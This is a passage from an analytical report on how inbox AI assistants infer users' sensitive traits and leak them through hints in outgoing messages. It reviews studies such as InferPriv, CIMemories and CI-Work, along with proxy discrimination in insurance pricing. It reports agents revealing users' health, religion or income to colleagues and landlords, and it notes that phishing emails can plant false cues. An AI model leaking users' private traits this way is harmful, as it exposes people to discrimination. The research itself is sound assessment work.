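Radway and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which major data brokers were right only 24.4 per cent of the time on average. The comparison is lopsided because the brokers' figure covers only gender and age brackets, while PRIVA-SEE's five best guesses could be on any subject.

They also call their accuracy figures a lower bound, since a large company would have better models, more data and more computing time. That is a reasonable view of what such a company could achieve, but participants saw only a shortlist of the system's guesses, and those it left out may well have been worse.

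The mistakes follow patterns that an assessor can look for. A third of the inaccuracies were wrong assumptions about income, which can happen when a model assumes that a resident is as wealthy as their neighbourhood. Another 19 per cent got the timing wrong, and 12 per cent confused one person with another. For example, the system linked one participant to a horse because of a photo of the participant's daughter. Google's list of Gemini's known mistakes includes similar mix-ups.

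### A study that did read email

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) tested a system closer to an inbox assistant. Eighteen people exported their last 200 emails from Gmail, leaving out promotions and social notifications. Llama 3.3 read the emails in order, wrote statements about the person, each with a confidence score, and revised them as it read later messages. Each participant marked ten statements from the full system as right or wrong, and on average they marked 76 per cent as right.

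This result is a poor measure of how well the model could identify an illness. Many of the statements were mild, for example, that someone probably travelled often or was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu, and the system had a filter meant to keep out private material. Two hundred emails are also a small part of a mailbox that goes back ten years. Most participants came from an academic institution and the median age was 26, so they probably had fewer emails from hospitals than older people.

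The researchers also checked the confidence scores with the Brier score, which treats each confidence score as a probability, squares its distance from the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) and averages the results. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, and its errors came almost entirely from too little confidence. A system that attached 76 per cent to every statement would have scored about 0.18, so by this measure the varying confidence scores were hardly more useful than a constant.

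One participant noticed that the system had based a fairly confident statement about their interests on a phishing email. Anyone can email a person, so a mailbox contains strangers' attempts to persuade its owner or sell them things, as well as facts about the owner. A malicious sender could plant false cues. Another participant was surprised that the system named some of their friends. Participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements as breaching their privacy preferences.

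### Why most flags for a rare trait can be wrong

A model can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most of the people it flags as having a rare condition. Suppose 2 per cent of people have the condition, and a model detects 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. In a group of 10,000, 200 people have the condition, and the model flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 who do not have it. Of the 650 people it flags, only 160, or about 25 per cent, have the condition.

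If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of true cases that the model detects, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The same model does much better on common traits:

| Base rate | Correctly flagged, per 10,000 people | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |
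| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Overall accuracy does not show this. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the model classifies 94.7 per cent of the group correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent correctly, but it would be useless.

For 80 per cent of its flags to be right at that base rate, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 0.4 per cent of people without the condition. Average scores are a poor guide to how a model performs at such low false-alarm rates. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked models whether two transcripts came from the same speaker, two models had almost identical average scores, but with false alarms limited to 1 per cent, one recognised more than twice as many true matches as the other.

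An insurer might find a model worth using even if three-quarters of its flags are wrong. In the example, the people it flags are about twelve times as likely to have the condition as the average person. If the condition is expensive enough, the insurer could profit by charging all 650 of them more, and it would have little reason to identify the 490 who are paying extra for an illness they do not have.

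Those 490 people may never learn why they are paying more, which makes the diagnosis hard for them to disprove. A wrong guess can also lead to discrimination. PRIVA-SEE inferred that one participant was probably Hispanic or Latino because the area had a large Hispanic population. A lender acting on the same inference could refuse a loan to a non-Hispanic neighbour because it believed they were Hispanic.

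People seem to mind being misdescribed. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. The users were mostly curious, but they were uncomfortable with inferences that misrepresented them and with accurate ones they did not want the system to have or use. A few PRIVA-SEE participants, by contrast, were happy for the system to overestimate their wealth or success. They might feel differently if a company used an inflated income estimate to set the price they paid.

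### What a sound test of an inbox assistant would need

A sound test would use the real mailboxes of people who have agreed to it. Earlier research cited by Monteiro and colleagues found that people struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their text, so the researchers should show participants realistic examples before they sign up. The friends and relatives who wrote to them will not have agreed to the test, so the researchers should keep the messages on machines they control, delete them afterwards and publish no details about correspondents.

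Researchers should establish people's true traits before the model reads anything, using a source outside the mailbox. For a diagnosis this could be a medical record, but for religion it has to be the person's own answer. Researchers also need enough people who have the trait. A trait with a base rate of 2 per cent would appear in about ten people in a random sample of 500. If the model detected eight of those ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. It makes more sense to recruit people with the trait deliberately, then use the formula above to calculate how often a flag would be right in the general population.

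Researchers should at least compare the model's accuracy with the base rate, but a decision-maker usually knows more than the base rate. An insurer, for example, has the applicant's age and address from the application form. Researchers should therefore also measure how well someone could guess the trait from the form alone, because only the improvement over that guess is due to the mailbox.

A test of an inbox assistant must let the assistant say that it does not know. *InferPriv* (2026) instructs the guessing model to leave unused guesses blank and to distinguish the writer from relatives. An inbox test should do the same, and should score "the user has diabetes" separately from "someone in the family has diabetes". It should also report how often the assistant answered, because missing answers can make a system look better than it is. Khan and colleagues tested one system that was right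 82 per cent of the time for users whom every system could process, but only 57 per cent when the users it had failed to process counted against it.

When the assistant does answer, it should give a calibrated confidence score, meaning that about 70 per cent of the inferences it rates at 70 per cent are true. Researchers need to check this for each trait, on people whose data they did not use to adjust the scores. Current systems may not meet this standard. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated inferences about themselves, and the model's confidence was consistently lower than their ratings. The paper recommends using the scores to rank inferences rather than as probabilities.

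Researchers should ask the assistant directly whether the user has a given illness, to see what it can infer. They should also give it a week of ordinary tasks to see what it infers without being asked.

Invented emails are useful for a trial run, but they cannot show how often an assistant would be right about real people. Researchers can plant a prescription collected for a neighbour, a cancelled appointment, three messages about a single hospital visit and a phishing email about a miracle cure, then count how often the assistant draws a wrong inference from each. An assessor can also use invented emails to trace routes.

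## Measuring what the assistant's own messages give away

A correct inference about someone's health does little harm while it stays between them and their assistant, but the assistant also writes to other people. Suppose a colleague who books hotels asks an employee whether she needs anything for a work trip. Her assistant, which has read her medical records, asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The reply never mentions diabetes, but the colleague can easily guess that she has it. *InferPriv*, which gives this example, calls the problem inferential leakage, meaning that the assistant doesn't state a trait but gives the recipient enough clues to infer it.

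### Privacy as appropriate flow

Most tests of what assistants disclose draw on contextual integrity, a theory that *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. According to the theory, privacy means that information flows as the norms of a particular setting allow, not that it stays secret. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things such a norm must specify: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is sent.

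If one of the five changes, sharing the same fact can become inappropriate. A landlord can expect to see a tenant's finances but not their medical history. Dana's clinic can remind her of an appointment, but her assistant should not tell an insurer about it.

Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern a piece of data are adequate for whatever people can infer from it. A hotel can properly know that a guest wants a fridge, but that doesn't make it proper for a colleague to learn the guest's diagnosis from that request.

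*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applied the five features to language models and argued that the models do not understand context. Researchers then began turning the theory into tests of AI agents.

### Tests that look for a known secret

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from 493 short descriptions of an improper flow, each with all five features filled in. GPT-4 expanded each description into a story and then into a simulated session. In each session, an agent has already searched the user's email, calendar or notes and only has to write the final message. In one case, the agent has seen a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar and is helping him email his manager. Even with an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked the sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent. Yet GPT-4 did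 well when asked directly whether this kind of sharing was acceptable.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicas of a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or note that contained irrelevant private facts, such as a medical appointment. GPT-4o leaked such facts in 36 per cent of tasks. Most leaks occurred in long pieces of free writing. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

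Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that models seem far more careful when asked about privacy than when they act. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its "privacy" scores for acting are identical to the task-completion scores in their main results. With the privacy scores from those results, the three GPT models still look better when asked than when acting, one of them only slightly, but the two Llama models look worse. A model's answers about privacy can make it look more or less careful than it is, so they are a poor substitute for checking what it sends.

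*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to the decisions that matter here, because the recipients include loan officers, landlords and insurance agents. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each and gave models all of a person's facts along with a task, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 played three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and labelled which facts each task needed and which it would be wrong to share. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

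One loan application written by a model included the applicant's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms, and a model's message to a landlord about a lease included the suspension of the applicant's nursing licence. Over five attempts at every task, GPT-5 revealed 25 per cent of the facts at least once where it should have withheld them. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed 44 per cent and Qwen3 32B 69 per cent. GPT-4o revealed the fewest, 15 per cent, but it also included only 44 per cent of the facts that recipients needed.

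These figures describe what leaks over long use rather than the risk in a single letter. GPT-5 revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task with one attempt, and 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it was marked against its own judgement of what was appropriate.

In CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed the judging model to count a fact as revealed only if the message explicitly stated its entire value, and to ignore anything implied. The request for a fridge and a low-sugar breakfast would therefore count as revealing nothing.

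In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) had an agent with access to Gmail-style records write 149 emails. They counted a leak when an email stated or paraphrased a private fact, and also when the recipient could work it out from the wording. A second model checked each draft before it went out, but 11 per cent of the tasks still ended in a leak. This rose to 28 per cent when the request pressed for exact values, raw records or "all relevant details". An insurer or landlord could easily put wording like that on an ordinary form.

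However, the model that marked these emails was given the list of secrets. Hints are much easier to notice when you already know the answer, so a stranger might have learned nothing from some of these leaks. The marking model also came from the same family as the agent and the checker, so it may have missed the same kinds of leaks they did.

### InferPriv and the uninformed reader

InferPriv, published in October 2026, measures what an assistant's finished reply reveals by giving it to a model that doesn't know the user's sensitive trait. The researchers created 10 personas, each with 27 everyday facts, such as their job, diet, recent purchases and a meeting they couldn't move. They added three records pointing to one of 10 sensitive traits: type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. The assistant had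 to answer one of 10 routine requests about travel, lodging, meals or a work schedule. After leaving out impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, the researchers had 950 test cases.

If a task requires a sensitive fact, sharing that fact is not a leak. Three models judged whether each task required anything stated in the sensitive records, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The assistant could do the task without the records in 98 of the 100 combinations of trait and task, and only these count towards the leakage score.

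Each assistant wrote five replies per instance. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each reply on its own and made up to three guesses about the writer's private traits. The measure is:

leakage = average over all cases of [max *I*(*yᵢ*) − max *I*(*zᵢ*)]

Here *y₁* to *y₅* are the replies written with the sensitive records, and *z₁* to *z₅* are replies to the same request written without them. *I* is 1 if the reader's guesses include the trait and 0 otherwise. "Max" takes the highest value among the five replies, so one revealing reply is enough for the case to count.

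The subtraction removes guesses that don't depend on the sensitive records. A reader might guess "low income" because a persona's hobbies sound cheap, and sometimes be right by luck. If the reader names the trait in 30 of 100 cases with the records and 5 of 100 without them, the leakage is 25 per cent. PRIVA-SEE lacked a comparable control.

The table shows the results as percentages. The first number in each cell is for an ordinary instruction to personalise the reply, and the second is for the same instruction with a warning not to overshare.

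| Model | States the trait | Leaks it on the first guess | Leaks it within three guesses | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 → 0.0 | 35.8 → 21.0 | 40.8 → 25.2 | 95.1 → 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 → 0.9 | 23.5 → 14.6 | 26.1 → 16.2 | 90.9 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 → 0.0 | 16.6 → 13.0 | 19.4 → 16.3 | 92.0 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 → 2.9 | 53.7 → 23.9 | 55.7 → 27.4 | 97.5 → 96.2 |
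| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 → 14.7 | 59.7 → 33.4 | 61.3 → 37.4 | 97.1 → 94.8 |

With the privacy instruction, the first three models stated the trait in under 1 per cent of cases, but the reader could still name it within three guesses in 16.2 to 25.2 per cent. A company that only searched outgoing messages for the names of illnesses and religions would conclude that these assistants almost never revealed the trait.

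The gap looks larger than it might because InferPriv defines stating a trait narrowly. A reply states type 1 diabetes only if it contains a term such as "diabetes", "diabetic" or "T1D". In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol replied to a conference invitation for a persona called Paula and asked the hotel for a fridge suitable for storing insulin. This counted as a hint, though most people would call it a disclosure. Requests for a halal meal or certified kosher food also counted as hints. Counting these cases as stating the trait would not reduce the total leakage, since the reader can name the trait either way. But a better word list would catch more of them than the near-zero figures suggest.

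Subtler cues included fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks and an aisle seat, which suggested pregnancy, and a longer ride to save money, which suggested low income. Several requests came from work, including one about a company dinner, so some of these cues would reach the user's employer or colleagues directly.

### What a privacy instruction changes

InferPriv tested an instruction telling the assistant to include only the personal details the recipient needed to understand and act on the request. Averaged over the five models, the instruction cut the rate of stating the trait by about five-sixths, but it cut first-guess leakage by less than half. The models seem better at avoiding certain words than at predicting what a reader can infer.

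Leakage also persisted when the model reasoned more. Without the privacy instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the rate of stating the trait from 18.1 to 4.9 per cent, but reduced first-guess leakage only from 42.2 to 35.4 per cent. With the instruction, leakage was about the same at every level of effort.

Removing the trait's name from the assistant's records made almost no difference. With the privacy instruction and the original records, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked the trait on the first guess in 21.0 per cent of cases. The rate was 20.6 per cent when the researchers deleted words like "diabetes" but left in references to insulin and glucose monitors. When the memory instead contained a plain statement that the person had diabetes, the rate was 14.0 per cent. This matters for inbox assistants, which mostly work from records rather than plain statements.

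Task completion hardly changed, but this measure could miss harm caused by the instruction, because InferPriv counts only needs that the user's records state explicitly, such as a meeting at a fixed time. If the instruction made Paula's assistant leave out the fridge, she would have nowhere to keep her insulin, but the completion score would stay the same.

Tests that count more of what the recipient needs do show that privacy instructions can make messages less complete. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office agents that search email, chats and calendars before writing to someone. A privacy instruction reduced the share of GPT-5's messages containing anything sensitive from 28 to 21 per cent, but it also reduced the share of necessary information that got through from 93 to 81 per cent. Users can also easily increase leaks. Someone who badly wants a loan, for example,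 may well ask an assistant to be thorough and point it to particular sources of information. In *CI-Work*, the first request increased leaks from GPT-5, and the second nearly doubled the share of its messages with a leak.

GPT-5 also leaked information more often in messages to superiors (36 per cent) than in messages to people outside the company (17 per cent). If this holds for newer models, an employee may be at more risk from an assistant's email to a manager than from one to an insurer.

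An agent can be useful without often leaking private information. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents with access to personal apps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81 per cent of the tasks and leaked in 14 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 97 per cent and leaked in 98 per cent. They had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so these figures are useful for comparing agents but do not show how often agents leak in everyday use.

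### How far this applies to real decisions

Nobody has measured how often a real assistant's messages reveal a trait to a real insurer, lender, employer or landlord. InferPriv covers hints and uses a reader who doesn't already know the trait, but its messages go to people such as travel coordinators, colleagues and friends. CIMemories includes loan officers but does not cover hints. An assessor could combine these approaches by having an assistant write rental or loan applications with and without a clinic letter in its data, then asking people who handle such applications what they can tell about the applicant.

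Human readers could be better or worse than GPT-5.6 Luna at inferring private traits. The researchers told the model to act as an adversary and look for such traits, whereas a busy letting agent may not notice a request for low-sodium food. But a person who knows the applicant, or has earlier emails from them, has more information than one reply provides. InferPriv's recipients also never ask leading questions, which the results from Cai and colleagues suggest matter a great deal.

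Tests on invented people differ from real use in other ways too. InferPriv gives the assistant all 30 of a persona's records every time, and 3 of them concern the sensitive trait. An assistant working in a real inbox would first have to find the relevant emails, such as a letter from a clinic. Real users may also read a draft and delete a revealing line, such as one about insulin, before sending it.

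Counting a case as a leak if any of five replies gives the trait away also raises the figures. The rate for a single reply could be anywhere from about a fifth of the figure in the table, if only one of the five gives the trait away in each leaked case, to the full figure, if all five do. InferPriv does not report where in this range the rate falls.

InferPriv also can't show how often such guesses would be right about people in general. Its leakage score compares personas who have the trait with the same personas without any sensitive records, so it leaves out cases such as people who avoid salt but have normal blood pressure.

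Researchers also disagree about what should count as a violation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models often borrows contextual integrity without following its basic principles, which can lead to wrong conclusions. InferPriv is open to this criticism because it treats any inference of a protected trait as a violation, whoever makes it. One of its tasks is a dinner with friends. If a Muslim guest's assistant asks those friends for halal food, it has probably not breached the guest's privacy in Nissenbaum's sense, and the guest may be glad it asked. The same request to an employer could be harder to justify, depending on what the user has already told people at work.

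### How to ask for a fridge

An assistant can often get what the user needs without giving the reason. For example, InferPriv suggests asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning the medication. The other rows in this table apply the same idea to cues from InferPriv's results.

| Revealing request | Trait it points to | More discreet request |
|---|---|---|
| A fridge for storing insulin | Diabetes | "Does the room have a fridge?" |
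| Back before sundown on Friday | Judaism | "I need to be back by 3 pm on Friday." |
| Fully cooked food and no alcohol | Pregnancy | "Could you send me the menu?" |
| A longer ride to save money | Low income | "I'll take the bus." |

The discreet version works because many people without the trait would make the same request. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 hotel guests use insulin and half of them ask for a fridge, while a tenth of the other 990 ask for one to store baby milk or leftovers. Only 5 of the 104 guests who ask, or about 5 per cent, use insulin. Among guests whose request mentions insulin, nearly all use it.

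Several requests can together reveal a trait even if each one is discreet, so Paula's assistant should leave breakfast out of its requests and let her choose from the buffet. Someone who has to be back by 3 pm every Friday in winter will also reveal a pattern, however neutral each message is.

Leaving out the reason can also cause problems, because a hotel may treat a fridge as a luxury and charge for it, or offer a minibar that doesn't stay cold enough for medicine. InferPriv recommends that the assistant explain what a message could reveal and get the user's approval before sending it. Paula might then decide to tell the hotel about the insulin herself and say nothing to the coordinator at work.

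## Working out whether a prediction rests on a protected trait

A colleague who guesses a diagnosis from a request for a fridge knows what they have guessed, but a pricing model given a similar hint produces only a number, which doesn't show what the prediction rests on. If Dana's premium goes up because the insurer has her clinic reminder, the increase may reflect her probable genes or something else that people with such reminders tend to have in common, such as frequent visits to the doctor. To tell which, an assessor has to find out why the reminder predicts claims.

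### A Facebook group that predicts claims

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as disparate impact that is itself useful to the decision-maker. It may be useful because the decision-maker wants to harm a protected group, or because the protected trait predicts something of legitimate interest, such as future insurance claims, that no permitted data captures more directly.

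In one example, a life insurer uses a model that sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group campaigning for better access to BRCA testing for African Americans. Many members probably have relatives with BRCA-related cancers, so the higher prices fall heavily on people with a genetic risk. That link is presumably also why the model gave weight to membership. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on the basis of genetics, even if none of its staff has thought about genes.

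The group probably has many Black members, so the higher price also harms Black applicants more than others. But Prince and Schwarcz think the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race. Their reasoning amounts to testing whether the neutral factor still predicts claims after the trait is added to the model. Group membership would probably add nothing if the model had data on each applicant's genetic risk, but it would predict claims as well as before if the model had data on race instead.

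The conclusion about race assumes that differences in life expectancy between Black and other applicants are due to things like income and access to healthcare. If the insurer has no data on those, membership could predict some of the difference, and the insurer would to that extent be discriminating by proxy on race too. Even if it is not, the harm to Black applicants is a disparate impact, which some laws forbid.

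Insurers' use of credit records shows why the reason behind a prediction matters. People with low incomes tend to have worse credit records and may be more likely to claim for small losses. If that is why credit records predict claims, they are a proxy for income. But people who are careful with credit may also be careful drivers, which Prince and Schwarcz say fits much of the evidence better. Poorer customers pay more in both cases, but only the first explanation makes it proxy discrimination. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated this in 2007 by adding race and neighbourhood income to models of car insurance claims, and Colorado's insurance regulator has since used the same logic, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

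### Causal, opaque and indirect links

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three kinds of proxy discrimination according to why a protected trait predicts the outcome. That reason determines whether more data would solve the problem.

In the causal kind, the trait causes the outcome. People with enough repeats of a certain sequence in the HTT gene will almost certainly develop Huntington's disease, and no other information predicts it better. A model without the test result could instead use stand-ins such as family history or visits to a support group's website, and more data would only provide more of them.

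In the opaque kind, the trait stands for something that matters but that the decision-maker cannot measure or does not fully understand. For instance, young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. Prince's *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an insurer that is not allowed to consider sex, which could therefore find that shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims. Data on sudden braking measures care more directly, so it would make the shopping data less useful. But this fix would reduce privacy, because it requires the kind of driving data that General Motors sold.

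Indirect proxy discrimination is the easiest kind to fix, because the protected trait stands in for something the decision-maker could have measured. Suppose a job requires tall people and the employer's model has no data on height. The model may use applicants' Netflix viewing as a stand-in for sex, and sex as a stand-in for height. The employer could avoid this by asking applicants how tall they are.

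A single prediction can involve all three. Women live longer than men partly because of biological factors such as hormones, partly because of social factors that are hard to measure, and partly because of habits such as smoking that an insurer can ask about. A life insurer that uses social media likes as a stand-in for sex benefits from all of these. Prince and Schwarcz concede that it may be impossible to work out in advance how likely a particular model is to discriminate by proxy.

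### Why removing the obvious proxies is not enough

An insurer builds a pricing model by giving an algorithm records of past customers and what each one cost. The algorithm searches for combinations of data that predict the cost, without using any theory of why they do. If carriers of a gene variant cost more, any data that helps distinguish carriers from other people will improve the predictions. When the insurer deletes the best proxy for the variant, the algorithm gives more weight to the next best.

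The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bans the obvious proxies. Its definition of genetic information covers family medical history, taking part in genetic research and seeing a genetic counsellor, as well as test results. But Prince and Schwarcz point out that a model without any of these could use membership of a social media page about genetics, or combine location, browsing and shopping data, none of which looks suspicious alone. Similarly, New York and California have extended their definitions of race to include hairstyles, but a model could use purchases of hair products instead.

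Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when a law bans the use of a trait that helps predict an outcome in ways permitted data can't capture more directly. This seems too strong for rare traits. Huntington's disease affects roughly one person in 10,000 in Europe and North America, so an insurer with 100,000 customers might have about ten cases, too few for an algorithm to learn much from support group membership. Less obvious proxies also tend to be less accurate, so removing the obvious ones can still reduce the harm.

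An inbox assistant could ease both of these limits. Few customers use any one genetics clinic or belong to any one mailing list, but a language model can recognise what the different clinics and lists have in common. If it turned these cues into a single label, "likely carrier", the insurer's algorithm would have many more examples to learn from. The label would probably also be more accurate than any single cue.

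### Three prices for the same person

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) express the problem in formulas in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), they were the first to define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically, although Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same correction in 2011. In these formulas, *x* is all the data the insurer may use about a person, and *d* is the person's value for the protected trait, such as "carrier". The prices cover only expected claims, not expenses or profit.

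An insurer that used the trait openly would charge cost(*x*, *d*), the expected cost of someone with that data and that trait. Lindholm and colleagues call this the best-estimate price. An insurer that leaves the trait out charges the average cost of everyone with the same *x*, which equals:

price that ignores the trait = sum over *d* of cost(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* given *x*)

P(*d* given *x*) is the probability that a person with data *x* has trait *d*. It affects the price even though the insurer never has to calculate it, because the average cost of past customers with the same data reflects how many of them had the trait.

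The discrimination-free price replaces that probability with the trait's share of all customers:

discrimination-free price = sum over *d* of cost(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*)

The data *x* can still affect the price through the cost, but no longer by indicating who is likely to have the trait.

Some invented figures for Dana's case show the difference. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants are carriers, and that carriers cost an insurer 500 a year on average while everyone else costs 100. Ten per cent of applicants have a clinic reminder in their mailbox, and 80 per cent of those applicants are carriers. The reminder itself doesn't affect costs, so carriers cost 500 on average with or without one.

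Of 1,000 applicants, 100 have the reminder, and 80 of them are carriers. The other 900 include 20 carriers. The prices are:

- ignoring the trait, with the reminder: 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 100 = 420
- ignoring the trait, without the reminder: (20 × 500 + 880 × 100) ÷ 900 = about 109
- discrimination-free, for everyone: 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140

Dana has the reminder, so her insurer charges her 420, although it has never asked about her genes. If she is one of the 20 people with a reminder who are not carriers, she pays more than four times what she costs the insurer. The 20 carriers without a reminder pay about 109. The reminder also fails Prince and Schwarcz's test, because it would not improve the prediction if the insurer knew who the carriers were.

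Both ways of pricing bring the insurer 140,000 from the 1,000 applicants, and they differ only in who pays.

### Better inference brings back the banned price

The more accurately the cue identifies carriers, the closer the insurer's prices are to those it would charge if it used the trait openly. In this table, the cue always appears in 10 per cent of mailboxes, and only its accuracy changes. The last column shows the typical difference between a person's two prices (the square root of the average squared difference).

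| Carriers among people with the cue | Price with the cue | Price without it | Typical distance from the open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| 50% | 300 | 122 | 107 |
| 80% | 420 | 109 | 75 |
| 95% | 480 | 102 | 39 |
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 0 |

At 10 per cent, the cue does not help identify carriers, and everyone pays the discrimination-free price. At 100 per cent, the insurer charges the same prices it would charge if it had everyone's test results. A rule that only forbids insurers to ask for those results therefore protects people less as inference improves.

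Accurate inference affects the price only if the trait affects the cost. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, show that both conditions are necessary, and *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) likewise describes proxy discrimination as the combination of these two effects. If carriers cost no more to insure than anyone else, the reminder could identify all of them without changing any premium. Similarly, if knowing a driver's sex did not help a car insurer predict claims once it had driving data, it would not matter how easily the insurer could infer the driver's sex.

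Lindholm and colleagues also define proxy discrimination formally, by comparing two insurers that have the same share of carriers, the same share of people with a reminder and the same costs for each kind of customer. The insurers differ only in how closely the reminder is linked to being a carrier. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it produces the same prices at both. Ignoring the trait fails this test, because Dana would pay 420 at an insurer where 80 per cent of people with reminders are carriers, but 140 at one where 10 per cent are. The discrimination-free price is 140 at both.

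### Tobacco receipts and other cues with an effect of their own

Tobacco receipts differ from Dana's clinic reminder because smoking itself makes people ill. That gives an insurer a good reason to charge smokers more, but in some places smoking is also a clue to a person's sex. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 589 health insurance customers, in which most smokers are women and women claim more often than men.

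| | Claims by women | Claims by men | Expected claims per person, ignoring sex | Discrimination-free figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 from 133 women | 4 from 24 men | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 from 131 women | 48 from 301 men | 0.176 | 0.184 |

If the insurer ignores sex, smokers pay about 30 per cent more than non-smokers. Much of that difference arises because 85 per cent of the smokers are women, compared with 30 per cent of the non-smokers. The discrimination-free price weights women and men by their shares of all customers, for smokers and non-smokers alike, and the extra charge for smoking falls to about 9 per cent. The insurer can still use tobacco receipts, but only as evidence of smoking.

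The correction can also raise the price for smokers. This would happen if women claimed more often but smoked less than men, because ignoring sex would then make smoking look less harmful than it is. Such cases are one reason Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not seek to correct historical or current injustices.

The method also has practical drawbacks. In the smoking example, the corrected prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. The insurer can make up the shortfall by weighting women at 48.3 per cent instead of their actual share of 44.8 per cent. Discrimination-free prices also predict individual costs less accurately. In a simulation in *What is fair?*, the average squared error was 100 when the insurer used sex openly, 197 when it ignored sex and 218 when it used the discrimination-free price.

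An insurer could struggle to adopt the method alone. If Dana's insurer charged everyone 140, a competitor that ignored the trait could offer 109 to people without a clinic reminder. Those customers would have a reason to switch, leaving Dana's insurer with people who cost 420 on average but pay 140. The correction is therefore more realistic as a rule for the whole market than as a voluntary policy.

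Calculating cost(*x*, *d*) also raises a privacy problem, because the insurer needs to know which past customers were carriers, and the law may forbid it to collect that information. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem with a neural network that needs the trait for only some customers. On invented data, the network did much better than a model that discarded incomplete records. But the insurer still needs to know the trait for some people, and the network learns to infer it for everyone else.

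The formula can also fail when a cue identifies carriers perfectly. If every person whose mailbox contains a certain letter is a carrier, the insurer has no data on what a non-carrier with that letter would cost. It has to drop the letter from the model or make an assumption, such as that the letter itself has no effect on cost. That assumption is reasonable for a letter, but less so for a medicine that only carriers take.

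### Other definitions of proxy discrimination

People often mean different things by "proxy discrimination". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys definitions, some based on statistical association and others on causal effects or intentions. *Defining Discrimination In Insurance* (2022), a guide for actuaries, explains how people in insurance use such terms but does not endorse any definition. When a company says its model is free of proxies, an assessor should therefore ask which definition the company used.

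**Association.** The broadest approach treats anything that correlates with a protected trait as a proxy. It is simple and cautious, and a company can apply it before building a model. But nearly everything in a mailbox, including tobacco receipts, correlates with some protected trait, so a company that excluded every proxy would have little data left. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes whether a variable can act as a proxy from whether a model uses it as one. If an insurer can predict from its customers' data who is a carrier, the data can act as a proxy, but the insurer's prices may not depend on it in that way.

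**Intent.** Historically, proxy discrimination usually meant a deliberate attempt to get around the law. When US laws banned racial discrimination by banks and insurers in the mid-twentieth century, many of these companies instead refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice called redlining. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an employer had fired a worker shortly before he qualified for a pension. The US Supreme Court treated years of service as distinct from age, even though the two correlate, but said the case would be different if the employer had targeted workers with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

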